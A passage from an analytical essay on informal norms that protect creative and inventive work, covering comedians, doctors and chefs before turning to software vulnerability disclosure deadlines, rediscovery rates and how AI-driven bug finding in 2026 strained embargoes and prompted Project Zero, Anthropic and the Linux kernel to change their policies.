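Strandburg suggests that star comedians may gain too little from the clubs, and from the health of the trade, to stop using other comedians' jokes. Oliar and Sprigman treat Robin Williams's absence from comedy clubs as evidence of how harsh the sanction was, while to Strandburg it suggests that he could earn his living without other comedians' goodwill. Both may be right, since the disapproval may have made him miserable without threatening his career.

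Higher stakes also change how victims behave. According to Ellickson, the few Shasta landowners who broke with custom by asking for money tended to have unusually large losses. A norm of putting up with damage works when the loss is a few bales of hay, but people who have lost a great deal look for a stronger remedy.

### When outsiders can do the same thing

Doctors founded the American Medical Association (AMA) in 1847 and soon adopted a code of ethics that called it "derogatory to professional character" for a physician to patent a surgical instrument or medicine. Strandburg traces the rule's history in *Derogatory to Professional Character?*. A written code is closer to self-regulation than to an informal norm, but in the disputes she describes, doctors did much of the enforcing themselves by refusing to pay and by turning against colleagues who demanded money.

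The best-known dispute began in 1846, just before the AMA was founded, when William Morton, a dentist, and Charles Jackson, a physician and chemist, patented the use of ether to make surgery painless. Morton offered surgeons licences for a quarter of their fees. Another dentist, Josiah Flagg, replied in print that he would use ether without buying a licence, and physicians widely ignored the patent. Many still thought Morton deserved credit for the discovery, and some gave money to a fund for him. They changed their minds when he sued the New York Eye Infirmary for infringement. The court struck down the patent in 1862, and two years later the AMA opposed his request to Congress for compensation.

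Strandburg attributes the norm to the fact that doctors both invented and used treatments. Each doctor gave up possible royalties but in return could use everyone else's inventions, and a good invention earned its inventor a reputation among colleagues. The arrangement met the sixth condition because hardly anyone else was inventing treatments that doctors wanted to use.

By the middle of the twentieth century, drug invention had moved to company laboratories. The companies wanted to sell drugs rather than use them on patients, and doctors' esteem would not make up for lost revenue. Strandburg writes, "Community norms can only hope to govern community members." A doctor who declined to patent a drug could no longer keep drugs in general free of patents. In 1955 the AMA changed its principles to permit patents on both drugs and devices. Doctors still help to invent devices, but they usually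 need engineers and manufacturers, who expect payment.

Doctors continued to invent most surgical procedures themselves, and the norm survived in surgery. In the 1990s Samuel Pallin patented a stitchless incision for cataract surgery and demanded royalties from other surgeons. One of them, Jack Singer, refused to pay and denounced such patents at a medical meeting as an "insidious virus". When Pallin sued him, medical associations took Singer's side. In 1995 the AMA declared it unethical to use patents to limit the availability of medical procedures, and in 1996 Congress passed a law that prevents patent holders from obtaining remedies against medical practitioners who infringe such patents.

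This comparison is more informative than most case studies because it includes a failure. The same profession had similar rules about drugs and procedures, and kept the rule only where its own members did the inventing. Strandburg acknowledges that the history doesn't prove her explanation. Doctors had also opposed patents because they wanted to distinguish themselves from sellers of secret remedies, and that reason weakened when the government took over checking that drugs were safe. Since 1996 a statute has also backed the norm on procedures, though Strandburg notes that the norm covers more than the statute does and that doctors have hardly tested the cases the statute leaves out.

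The same failure occurs in restaurants, but by degree. The most admired chefs avoid copying because their reputations depend on originality. Raustiala and Sprigman report that the norm is weaker and copying much more common among less prestigious restaurants, which is how molten chocolate cake ended up on so many menus. The cooks at these restaurants can make the dish and don't need a famous chef to answer their questions.

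Similarly, *Standing Up for Stand-Up Comedy* (Pham, 2019) finds that comedians' norms protect them against joke theft within the industry but do little about theft outside it. Someone who reposts jokes on social media doesn't need bookings at comedy clubs, so a boycott wouldn't hurt him.

### Effective norms can be bad norms

A norm can meet all seven conditions and still do harm. Strandburg gives an unflattering explanation of why comedians enforce one another's claims to jokes. Each gives up the use of everyone else's jokes, so each must gain something in return. She suggests that the norm limits competition, because anyone who wants to work regularly has to keep producing new material. This keeps the number of working comedians down and leaves each a larger audience. The norm also keeps comedy fresh enough to compete with other entertainment.

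People have long suspected professional associations of restricting entry in the name of quality, and Strandburg compares the group she discusses to them. She doubts that the public loses much in this case, since it has many other forms of entertainment. That reasoning would not apply to a trade whose product has no close substitute. She also admits that her explanation is a bit of a "Just So Story".

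The comedians whom Oliar and Sprigman interviewed were gentler with beginners who borrowed material while looking for a style of their own. This fits poorly with the view that the norms serve a guild determined to keep newcomers out, since such a guild would presumably be harsher on beginners. But the comedians were tolerant partly because beginners play to small audiences, so the tolerance may end just when a newcomer becomes a competitor.

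Rothman (2009), in *Custom, Comedy, and the Value of Dissent*, objects to the content of the norms, which she considers restrictive. She worries that customs like these extend intellectual property further than the law does. She concludes that courts and legislatures should not defer to them, and she proposes ways for courts and comedians to disrupt them.

The comedian study strongly supports her case. Comedians treat a joke as its author's property forever, while copyright ends seventy years after the author's death. They also claim ideas, which copyright does not protect. One interviewee thought that anyone could use the idea of a couple having sex in a church, but that a comedian who added a priest catching them would own that idea as well as the joke. A comedian accused of theft has no neutral judge and no appeal, and the damage to his reputation may be far out of proportion to what he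 did.

Oliar and Sprigman list most of these defects themselves, but argue that a stronger copyright law would have its own drawbacks. As Smith's *Does Equity Pass the Laugh Test?* summarises their position, the norms protect the work that goes into new material, despite the danger of mob justice, and a stronger copyright law might drive the norms out. Sprigman later repeated the concession about appeals in *Some Positive Thoughts about IP's Negative Space* and reached the same conclusion. He added that the norm changed the kind of material comedians wrote more than the amount.

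This is a good argument against replacing the norms with copyright. It is less useful to a comedian who loses work over a theft he didn't commit, because he could reasonably ask for a fairer procedure without wanting a lawsuit.

The defence also covers mainly what happens inside the trade. Bair and Pedraza-Fariña (2018), in *Anti-Innovation Norms*, argue that norms which serve a group well can block work that crosses the group's boundaries. These norms govern which problems deserve attention, which methods are respectable, and what counts as good work. They begin as sensible ways to coordinate, but groups then enforce them too strictly because people favour existing practice and look for evidence that supports what they already think.

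Their main scientific example is astronomy, where researchers long preferred optical instruments. Those who wanted to use radio waves had trouble publishing in recognised journals, raising money and finding jobs. Decades later, radio astronomy led to the discovery of the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation that is evidence for the Big Bang. Such losses are hard to count because nobody complains about a discovery that a norm has prevented, whereas a comedian can complain to colleagues about a stolen joke.

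## How did security researchers get software vendors to accept disclosure deadlines?

Security researchers have had more success influencing companies outside their profession than doctors, who had no power over drug companies. The researchers look for flaws in other people's software, and they have got many of the vendors who sell it to accept a fixed date on which the finder publishes a flaw, whether or not a repair is ready.

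### From mailing lists to a 90-day clock

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use, for example to read a stranger's messages. Whoever finds one usually wants the vendor to release a patch that corrects it. The vendor may prefer to wait, because patches take engineers away from other work and customers who have never heard of the flaw aren't asking for one. Publishing the flaw puts pressure on the vendor and lets administrators switch off the faulty feature, but it also shows attackers where to look.

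In mailing-list debates in the 1990s, supporters of full disclosure, which means publishing everything about a flaw at once, argued that vendors fixed flaws only when someone called them out in public. Vendors answered that attackers would use the flaws before anyone could repair them. According to Kendra Albert's account, reproduced in Schneier's *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2025), the two sides settled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately, gives it time to repair the flaw, and then publishes.

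The compromise did not settle who sets the disclosure date. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) distinguishes coordinated disclosure from discretionary disclosure, in which the vendor decides whether to tell the public about the flaw at all. A researcher who accepts discretionary disclosure has no leverage over the vendor.

In October 2000 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a government-funded internet security project, stopped letting vendors decide when vulnerabilities were made public. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, announced that the centre would publish each vulnerability 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. It would credit the finder, and it could move the date if attackers were already using the flaw or if the repair required a change to an established standard. According to Government Technology, it would still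 not publish exploits, programs that show how to attack through a flaw. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day limit.

For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose when flaws would be disclosed. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took over six months and some never came. In July 2014, Google announced Project Zero, a full-time team of vulnerability researchers (Evans, 2014). The team gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details.

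Some vendors released patches on a fixed day each month, which could fall just after a deadline, so Google (2015) soon conceded a 14-day grace period to any vendor that named a release date within it. It also moved deadlines that fell on weekends or American public holidays. In 2021 Project Zero added 30 days between the patch and the publication of details to give users time to install the patch. The table follows the examples and rules in Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*.

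| When the vendor releases a patch | When the team publishes the details |
|---|---|
| Day 47 | Day 77 |
| Day 83 | Day 113 |
| Day 100, with a grace period | Day 120 |
| Not by day 90, and no grace period | Day 90 |

If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets 7 days instead of 90.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week of sending it. The notice gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires, but no technical detail. Willis, announcing the trial for the team, said it was meant to address a delay that the deadline did not cover. A chip maker can finish a fix well before the phone makers that use its chips pass it on to their customers, and with early notice the phone makers know to expect one.

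### A penalty the finder can impose alone

Each report that Project Zero sends to a vendor states when the report will become public. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes it. The team can impose this penalty without a vote on whether the vendor behaved badly and without help from a court or any other third party.

A French chef who distrusts a colleague also acts alone, by refusing to share information, but that hurts only a colleague who needs this particular chef's help. A security researcher reveals a flaw the vendor wants kept quiet, and the vendor can't prevent that by turning to a friendlier researcher. The researcher also has less to lose by punishing, because disclosure brings public credit for the discovery, whereas the chef may lose a favour in return. The problem Bendor and Swistak analysed, of getting bystanders to punish when doing so leaves them worse off, therefore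 hardly arises.

The penalty still depends on bystanders, because a vendor wouldn't worry about a publication that nobody read. Customers complain, journalists write stories, and attackers start working on the flaw. They act for their own reasons, so the norm doesn't depend on their support.

Vendors also have an incentive to meet the deadline. The researcher who found the flaw knows whether a patch has arrived, so a missed deadline is nearly certain to be noticed, and a vendor that delays usually gains only the savings from doing the work later.

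Vendors would ignore the threat of publication if they could talk Project Zero out of it. The team reports that by 2025 it had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, the longest being 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two widespread flaws in processors. If a vendor says it won't fix a flaw, the team publishes the details anyway, along with its own assessment of the vendor's answer. Schneier wrote in 2007 that giving vendors advance notice remains a good idea "only as long as full disclosure is the threat".

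The penalty also falls on users, who did nothing wrong. Project Zero replies that its reports usually describe only one of the several flaws an attack needs, that an attacker skilled enough to supply the others could have managed without the report, and that a patch normally follows soon after a missed deadline. This is reasonable for the team's own reports, but it doesn't cover every publication. In April and May 2026, a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published code demonstrating attacks on six Windows vulnerabilities. TweakTown reports that attackers used three of them shortly afterwards and that emergency patches followed, so the publication got the vendor to act but harmed its customers.

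### Do deadlines speed up patches?

Vendors meet most of Project Zero's deadlines. The team's 2019 count (quoted in AskWoody's *Google Project Zero*) and its July 2025 count both start around February 2015, when the grace period began, so the later count includes the earlier one.

| | 2019 count | 2025 count |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 1,434 | 1,927 |
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,224 (85%) | 1,629 (85%) |
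| Fixed in the grace period | 174 (12%) | 238 (12%) |
| Published without a patch | 36 (2.5%) | 60 (3.1%) |

Project Zero's totals for its whole history also imply that it published 35 of its first 204 vulnerabilities, or 17%, without a patch. Vendors met deadlines much more often after that, though partly because the grace period counted some slightly late patches as on time. The improvement may have partly reversed. Subtracting the 2019 count from the 2025 count leaves 493 vulnerabilities, of which the team published 24, or about 5%, without a patch. One possible reason is that the team has moved towards chips and their drivers, where a fix has to pass through more companies.

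Schoen (2022) examined the 376 vulnerabilities that the team reported from 2019 to 2021 under its standard deadline. Vendors had fixed 351, declined to fix 14, and left 11 open, 8 of them past the deadline. Repairs took 61 days on average, and vendor averages ranged from 25 days for Linux to 109 for Oracle, which had only seven fixed flaws in the sample. The yearly average fell from 67 days in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021.

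That fall is weaker evidence than it looks. Apple, Microsoft and Linux got faster, but Google was slightly slower in 2021 than in 2019. The biggest improvement was in a mixed group of smaller vendors and projects, whose average dropped from 63 days to 29. If each vendor's share of the reports had stayed at its 2019 level, this group would account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Schoen warns that the change in this group may reflect which products the team chose to examine.

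None of these figures shows how long the vendors would have taken without a deadline. In Project Zero's before-and-after comparison, one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and another vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates. The team doesn't name either vendor, and it is judging its own policy.

In Google Project Zero's table of its 2025 reports, Microsoft took between 75 and 103 days to fix each of 12 Windows flaws. This clustering suggests that Microsoft planned its work around the deadline, but it doesn't show whether the deadline sped up the fixes or allowed Microsoft to take three months. In 2026 Microsoft fixed two other Windows flaws in 8 and 19 days, so it can work much faster.

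The economists Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang studied flaws from 2001 to 2003 in the US National Vulnerability Database and concluded that disclosure speeds up patches. But *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a reanalysis of their data on the blog The Shape of Code, found that in the raw figures, publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than private ones. This is probably because finders tend to keep the most dangerous flaws private, and vendors hurry to fix those.

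After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blog's author concluded that patches took about 35% longer when finders had reported privately. This seems to misread the statistics. The model estimates the rate at which patches arrive, so a positive coefficient on private disclosure, like the one on severity, should mean that patches come sooner. The model also fits the data poorly, as the author admits, so the reanalysis is weak evidence either way.

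This research also does not directly test deadlines, because it compares flaws that are already public with flaws that are still private. A private report with a deadline counts as private, so a quick repair prompted by the threat of publication would look like an effect of secrecy.

Vendors may also patch quickly for reasons unrelated to finders. Several companies' products often share the same flaw, and Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) found in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* that the time a vendor took to patch depended on both the rivals and the companies in other markets that had the flaw. One explanation is that the first company to release a patch reveals the flaw to anyone who studies the change, which leaves the others exposed.

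Deadlines probably speed up the repair of the flaws they apply to. The record before 2014 was poor, vendors' behaviour changed, and the timing of their patches is consistent with deadlines having an effect. The effect on software in general is less certain. Schoen accepts that vendors may give Project Zero's reports special treatment because they trust the team and know it will publish. Project Zero also understands that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that have no deadline. In those cases, part of the gain comes from vendors handling other people's reports later.

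### It helps to be Google

Google, a very large company, backs Project Zero's staff. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, objects that this also makes them an interested party, because Google benefits when the public loses confidence in its competitors' products.

Google Project Zero publicizes delays in fixing Google's own products, which partly answers the objection that the team exists to embarrass rivals. As of 3 November 2026, it listed six of that year's reports as past their deadline and still unfixed, and five concerned Google products. In 2025, three flaws in a Google component called BigWave took about 200 days to fix. But these delays also show that a vendor can miss deadlines even when it employs the people who set them.

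Other well-funded finders have also had little trouble with vendors. The Zero Day Initiative buys vulnerability reports from researchers and passes them on to vendors with a 120-day deadline. Sabens (2019), in *Of ISOs and Attorneys*, recalls working on about 3,500 of its disclosures before any vendor contacted its legal department.

Four computer science students in Malta followed the same rule as Google, but the company they contacted treated it as a threat. They emailed FreeHour about flaws in its timetable app, gave it 90 days, and asked whether they might receive a reward. *Research Threats*, an archive of legal action against security researchers, records that police raided the homes of three of them, strip-searched them and took their computers. FreeHour said it had gone to the police on legal advice, partly because the email contained "a 90 day ultimatum".

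### What the law allows

The archive listed 75 confirmed incidents by July 2026. Some involve laws against unauthorised access to computers. A German court fined a programmer €3,000 after he found that a company's software exposed customer data. He said he had found the database password by opening a file in a text editor. Others involve copyright. The Polish train maker Newag sued researchers who had reported that its software disabled trains after competitors serviced them. Apple sued Corellium, whose platform researchers use to test iPhone software. In 2020 a judge accepted that Corellium might be making fair use of Apple's system, but left open whether it had unlawfully bypassed Apple's protections.

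It is hard to tell how many researchers such cases have deterred. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, call the well-known examples "inherently anecdotal". A list of 75 threats leaves out researchers who gave up before anyone threatened them, and it does not give the total number of reports for comparison.

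In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The policy covers researchers who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, who take care to avoid harm, and who use the results mainly to make such systems safer. It does not cover someone who finds flaws to extort money from a device's owner.

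The policy binds only federal prosecutors. *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, points out that companies can still bring civil suits and that some state hacking laws are even broader. JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* doubts that the policy will change much in practice. The Justice Department maintained that it had never been interested in prosecuting such research.

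Vendors can fill some of the gap with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow stated rules. These promises can also weaken researchers' position. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* recommends that a vendor publish its own deadline and protect only researchers who keep to it. A 2016 French statute goes further. According to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*, it protects researchers who act in good faith, provided they report the flaw only to the national cybersecurity agency. Researchers who accept that protection can't threaten to publish.

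Bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws, can have the same effect. Most bounty programmes leave publication to the vendor, and Albert warns that some require confidentiality agreements that permanently bar the researcher from discussing the flaw. The vendor can then pay for the report and fix nothing. Contract law thus allows a company to avoid the norm by paying each researcher who reports a flaw.

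The norm started without safe harbours. CERT/CC set its deadline in 2000 and Project Zero in 2014, years before the Justice Department's policy, and both had the resources of large institutions. Individual researchers need protection more, and following the norm may itself provide some, since EFF advises that reports that follow accepted practice are less likely to provoke legal action.

Researchers also punish companies that resort to the law. The archive's founder told The Daily Swig that its original version was meant to help researchers avoid such companies. In May 2026, Microsoft responded to Nightmare Eclipse by calling uncoordinated publication of attack code "never justifiable" and mentioning its Digital Crimes Unit, which brings cases against cybercriminals and those who help them. Nightmare Eclipse claimed to have reported the flaws to Microsoft first, and said Microsoft then deleted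 the account used for the reports. According to Notebookcheck, the security industry sided against Microsoft. Microsoft's critics included Katie Moussouris, who had pioneered the company's bounty programmes. Microsoft later said it did not intend to pursue anyone solely for legitimate research.

A finder needs no one's permission to publish but does need a place to do it, which gave Microsoft an option besides legal action. It owns GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and TweakTown reports that it had the researcher's account there suspended. Computer Weekly understood that GitLab, a competing site, had also banned the researcher.

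### Deadlines and the seven conditions

Disclosure deadlines meet some of the seven conditions easily and fail others.

| Condition | How disclosure deadlines fare |
|---|---|
| Few members, who keep dealing with each other | Met by Project Zero and the largest vendors, but not by a student and the maker of one app |
| Visible breaches | Met: the finder can tell whether a patch has appeared |
| Control of something members want | Met while the finder alone can reveal the flaw and has not signed away the right |
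| Bystanders who punish | Hardly needed for deadlines, but important when vendors threaten researchers |
| A small gain from each breach | Usually met, though some repairs, especially to hardware, are slow and expensive |
| Everyone able to do the act belongs | Not met: criminals and spies look for flaws too |
| Agreement on the rule | Mostly met: 90 days is common, but CERT/CC allows 45 and the Zero Day Initiative 120 |

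The third condition matters most. Comedians and chefs control things that their own colleagues need, so they can discipline only each other. A vulnerability gives its finder leverage over a company even if the company doesn't care what researchers think, so the researchers' norm can bind people outside their profession, which the doctors' norm could not do.

A researcher's leverage over a vendor depends on the flaw being secret. Project Zero adopted 90-day deadlines partly because attackers regularly find the same flaws as researchers and have no reason to wait before using them, so a vendor's delay leaves users in danger even if the researcher stays silent.

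## What happens to a disclosure deadline when many people can find the same flaw?

An embargo is an agreed period during which everyone who knows about a flaw keeps it secret. It protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw before the vendor fixes it. Researchers call an independent second discovery a rediscovery, and a 90-day deadline makes sense only if rediscovery within that time is unlikely.

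### How long does a flaw stay secret?

Suppose other people find a particular flaw at a combined average rate of r times a year, at random moments. The probability that none of them has found it after t days is

exp(−r · t / 365)

| Rate of rediscovery (r) | 5 days | 30 days | 45 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (once in ten years) | 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 1 (once a year) | 99% | 92% | 88% | 78% |
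| 10 (about every five weeks) | 87% | 44% | 29% | 8.5% |
| 52 (once a week) | 49% | 1.4% | 0.2% | almost nil |

A vendor that wants a 90% chance of repairing a flaw before anyone else finds it can take about a year if the rate of rediscovery, r, is 0.1 per year, but less than four days if r is 10.

The formula is crude because some flaws are much easier to find than others, and many people may start looking on the day a new AI model comes out. It also counts finders who quietly report the flaw to the same vendor and do users no harm.

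Two studies from 2017 put r near the top of the table. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and other software, and estimated that other people rediscovered 15% to 20% of them within a year. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 exploits from a private collection, and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying flaws in a year. RAND counted only flaws that became public, and the collection's owners may have favoured hard-to-find flaws, which could explain part of the gap.

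The disagreement between the two studies made little difference to a 90-day deadline. RAND's estimate implies an r of about 0.06 and the other study's implies 0.16 to 0.22, so a typical flaw had a 95% to 99% chance of staying secret for 90 days. Android was the exception, with an estimated 20% of flaws rediscovered in that time.

### What AI did to the rate

Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for 2026, but all the indirect evidence suggests that r has risen. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. That is perhaps a fiftyfold increase. If other finders sped up as much and were looking for the same flaws, an r of 0.1 would become 5, and the chance that a flaw stays secret for 90 days would fall from 98% to 29%.

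Different groups have also begun to find the same flaws. The security company VulnCheck noticed that several flaws on Anthropic's public list appeared to have been patched before Anthropic reported them. Another finder, AISLE, had supplied a fix for one of these, in the encryption library OpenSSL, well before Anthropic's report.

The clearest testimony comes from the security team of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In *Documentation*, a discussion on the kernel developers' mailing list, Tarreau (2026) wrote that duplicate reports were arriving at about one a day in the first week of May. He didn't give the total number of reports, so nobody can calculate r from this. He had also asked a locally run model to look for one class of bug across the kernel's networking code. Without any hint, it found a flaw that someone else had recently published.

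### Dirty Frag

An embargo can also fail because an outsider reads the patch for the flaw. This happened in May 2026 with Dirty Frag, a pair of Linux flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine.

Hyunwoo Kim found the two flaws and reported them privately to the Linux kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), he also submitted patches to the Linux networking developers' mailing list. On 7 May he sent the full details to a private mailing list for Linux distributors. A forum discussion, *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early*, quotes his timeline, which says that the embargo was to last five days but that he would publish if a third party published an exploit first. Somebody did so the same day, and Kim released everything with the distributors' agreement, although one of the flaws still had no patch.

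Some people suspected a leak. That evening SiCk (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, told a public security mailing list that at least one of the circulating exploits came from the public fix. Another researcher had remarked publicly that the repaired flaw resembled a recent serious one. SiCk read the fix, worked out what it repaired and published a demonstration. SiCk apologised to Kim, having had no contact with the people keeping the embargo and not having known that it ran until 12 May.

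This account covers only SiCk's own code, and The Record described the third party as unknown. If the account is right, nobody broke a promise, because the embargo applied only to the people on a private list and the fix was available to anyone who could understand it. Five days of secrecy would have been fairly safe even at an r of 10 if people had had to find the flaw unaided, which is what r measures, but here the fix pointed to it.

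SiCk's message doesn't mention AI, and skilled people could read patches this way long before 2026. James (2026), replying on the same list, thought the case showed how quickly people now turn a fix into an exploit. Silvanovich attributes the general speed-up to language models, and thinks it is reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as its patch appears.

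### Should anyone keep an AI-found flaw secret?

A week before Dirty Frag became public, Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, asked other open-source maintainers whether there was still any point in embargoing flaws found with language models. Maintainers look after open-source software, often as volunteers. Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, was tempted to assume that anyone could rediscover such a flaw.

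Stanley's other worry was overload. His projects already limited embargoes to 90 days, but he wrote the next day that handling so many reports in private was causing accidents that broke embargoes early. Developers were also pasting secret reports into public AI services to get help with repairs. More people could help if the reports were public from the start.

Colleagues gave him three arguments for keeping embargoes. Under some business licences, the AI provider agrees not to learn from a customer's conversations. New data takes about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than the embargo. The models are also slow and expensive, so saying that someone else could use one to find the flaw amounts to saying that anyone can find anything with enough time and money.

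The points about licences and the six-month lag address only the fear that a model will learn of a flaw from one user and reveal it to another. They don't cover the risk that two people will find the same flaw by running the same model on the same code. The argument about cost is stronger, but it weakens as models get cheaper, and Tarreau's experiment suggests that the cost was already low for some flaws. Stanley left the question open and kept advising colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes.

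Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, went further, proposing on 6 May that any security bug found with AI should count as public. Another senior developer agreed. Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, objected that a bug anyone could find is still known to few people, and that announcing it attracts attackers who would never have looked. Tarreau answered that criminals had probably been using such bugs for weeks or months already. Neither could observe what attackers knew, but the duplicates showed that honest finders were discovering the same bugs, and attackers can use the same tools.

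Tarreau then drafted a compromise, which the project adopted later that month. Under it, anyone who finds a kernel bug with AI help must treat the bug as public but must not publish code that triggers it. The finder should mention that such code exists, and the maintainers can ask for it privately. This keeps the part of the report that would most help an unskilled attacker out of public view.

Announcing the change, Torvalds wrote that AI-found bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret" (GamingOnLinux, 2026), and he complained that duplicates had made the private security list almost unmanageable. Tom's Hardware points out that people who report to a private list can't see what others have already sent, so secrecy was causing some of the duplicates. By 20 May, Coopersmith (2026) had added the maintainers of three widely used internet name servers to those who seemed to share Stanley's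 view.

This reverses the positions of the 1990s, when vendors wanted secrecy and researchers wanted to publish. The kernel's maintainers decided that embargoes, which are supposed to give them time to fix flaws, were wasting their time.

### More flaws than maintainers can repair

Much of the surge in reported flaws came from Anthropic. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners used Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released to the public, to search important software for flaws. *Policy Pulse*, a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reported in July 2026 that the programme had found 6,202 high- or critical-severity flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects.

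That number is the model's own estimate. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real flaws and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical. If the same share held for the rest, there would be nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws in total. Flaws that partners found in their own software are counted separately, and Anthropic put that count at more than ten thousand.

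Maintainers could not keep up even with the flaws Anthropic had reported so far, and some asked it to slow down. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the running totals for flaws of every severity as of May, and Anthropic (2026) gives them as of November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
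| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

Every flaw in the May column was more than five months old by November. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, at least 967 of the 1,596 would have had no patch that Anthropic knew of. By contrast, vendors fixed 85% of Project Zero's flaws within 90 days. The comparison is unfair to the maintainers, because many of Anthropic's reports went out without an independent check and may be false alarms, and projects sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But the difference is too large for these problems alone to explain.

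The threat of publication can't do much to hurry a volunteer with hundreds of reports to read. Anthropic also didn't consistently enforce its deadline. In November it acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed the 90-day limit without publication, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. This may have been considerate, but it made Anthropic's threat to publish less credible than Project Zero's.

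### Shorter deadlines

Anthropic decided to shorten its disclosure deadlines for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that the old deadlines were based on the assumption that repairs happen at human speed and that different people rarely find the same flaw. It says that rediscovery is increasing but gives no figure.

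| | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| High- or critical-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
| Silence from the maintainer before Anthropic tries an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if a maintainer is making progress and asks for one. Anthropic also tries to supply a candidate patch when it can, and to agree on a pace before sending one project many reports. The policy covers open-source software, and closed-source software that Anthropic has permission to examine.

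Project Zero announced its own change three days before Anthropic. It abolished the grace period and the extra 30 days after a patch, so it now publishes 90 days after the report whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Silvanovich says the team is phasing in the cuts because vendors warned that a sudden one would expose users while companies were still learning to work faster. Vendors also feared that they would fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of more serious ones, or that companies unable to meet the deadline would stop trying.

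The two policies differ on points that used to be fairly settled. Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix severe flaws, while Project Zero ignores severity because it doesn't affect how likely an attacker is to find a flaw. Anthropic still waits after a patch before disclosing the flaw, but Project Zero considers that wait useless. Vendors could once plan around 90 days, but they will now have to check who sent each report.

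### Is the 90-day norm finished?

The kernel's rule supports the view that it is. When ordinary tools repeatedly find the same flaw within days, no embargo long enough to be useful will hold. At an r of 10, even Anthropic's 30-day period would fail more than half the time.

The other view is that the norm needs shorter periods and better handling of reports. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse where companies and open-source projects can check findings, remove duplicates and decide which patches to distribute first. In August *Policy Pulse* called for similar improvements for those who receive reports, after the security firm Mandiant reported finding more than 100 critical flaws in two days with AI agents. These measures address the shortage of maintainers' time, which a shorter deadline alone would make worse.

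Each view probably fits different flaws. An embargo of a few weeks still makes sense for a flaw that only a few people have the means to find, but it makes very little sense for one that a cheap model can find on request. Ninety days appears to be ending as a universal standard, since both Project Zero and Anthropic are abandoning it. Both their policies still call for telling the vendor first and then publishing on a fixed date.

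The same problem affects any norm of secrecy. If N outsiders each find a secret at a rate a, their combined rate r is N times a, so a hundredfold increase in capable outsiders cuts the time a secret is expected to last by a factor of a hundred. Persuading the outsiders to join the norm offers limited protection. If each of 100 finders independently has a 99% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them do is only 37%. One person who publishes a secret ends it for everybody, whereas comedians can tolerate one joke thief in a hundred because he takes only some of their jokes.

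The number of outsiders who can find a flaw also grows without anyone recruiting them. *Policy Pulse* reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found the leading open-weight models about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four or five months earlier. With a gap of that size, it might take more than 90 days for open-weight models to be able to find a flaw that only the newest closed model can find now, but other users of the closed model could find it sooner.

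## Can norms govern what AI researchers publish?

An embargo on disclosing a software flaw fails when too many people can find the flaw themselves. OpenAI had the same problem in 2019, when it tried to slow the spread of a language model that other groups knew how to build.

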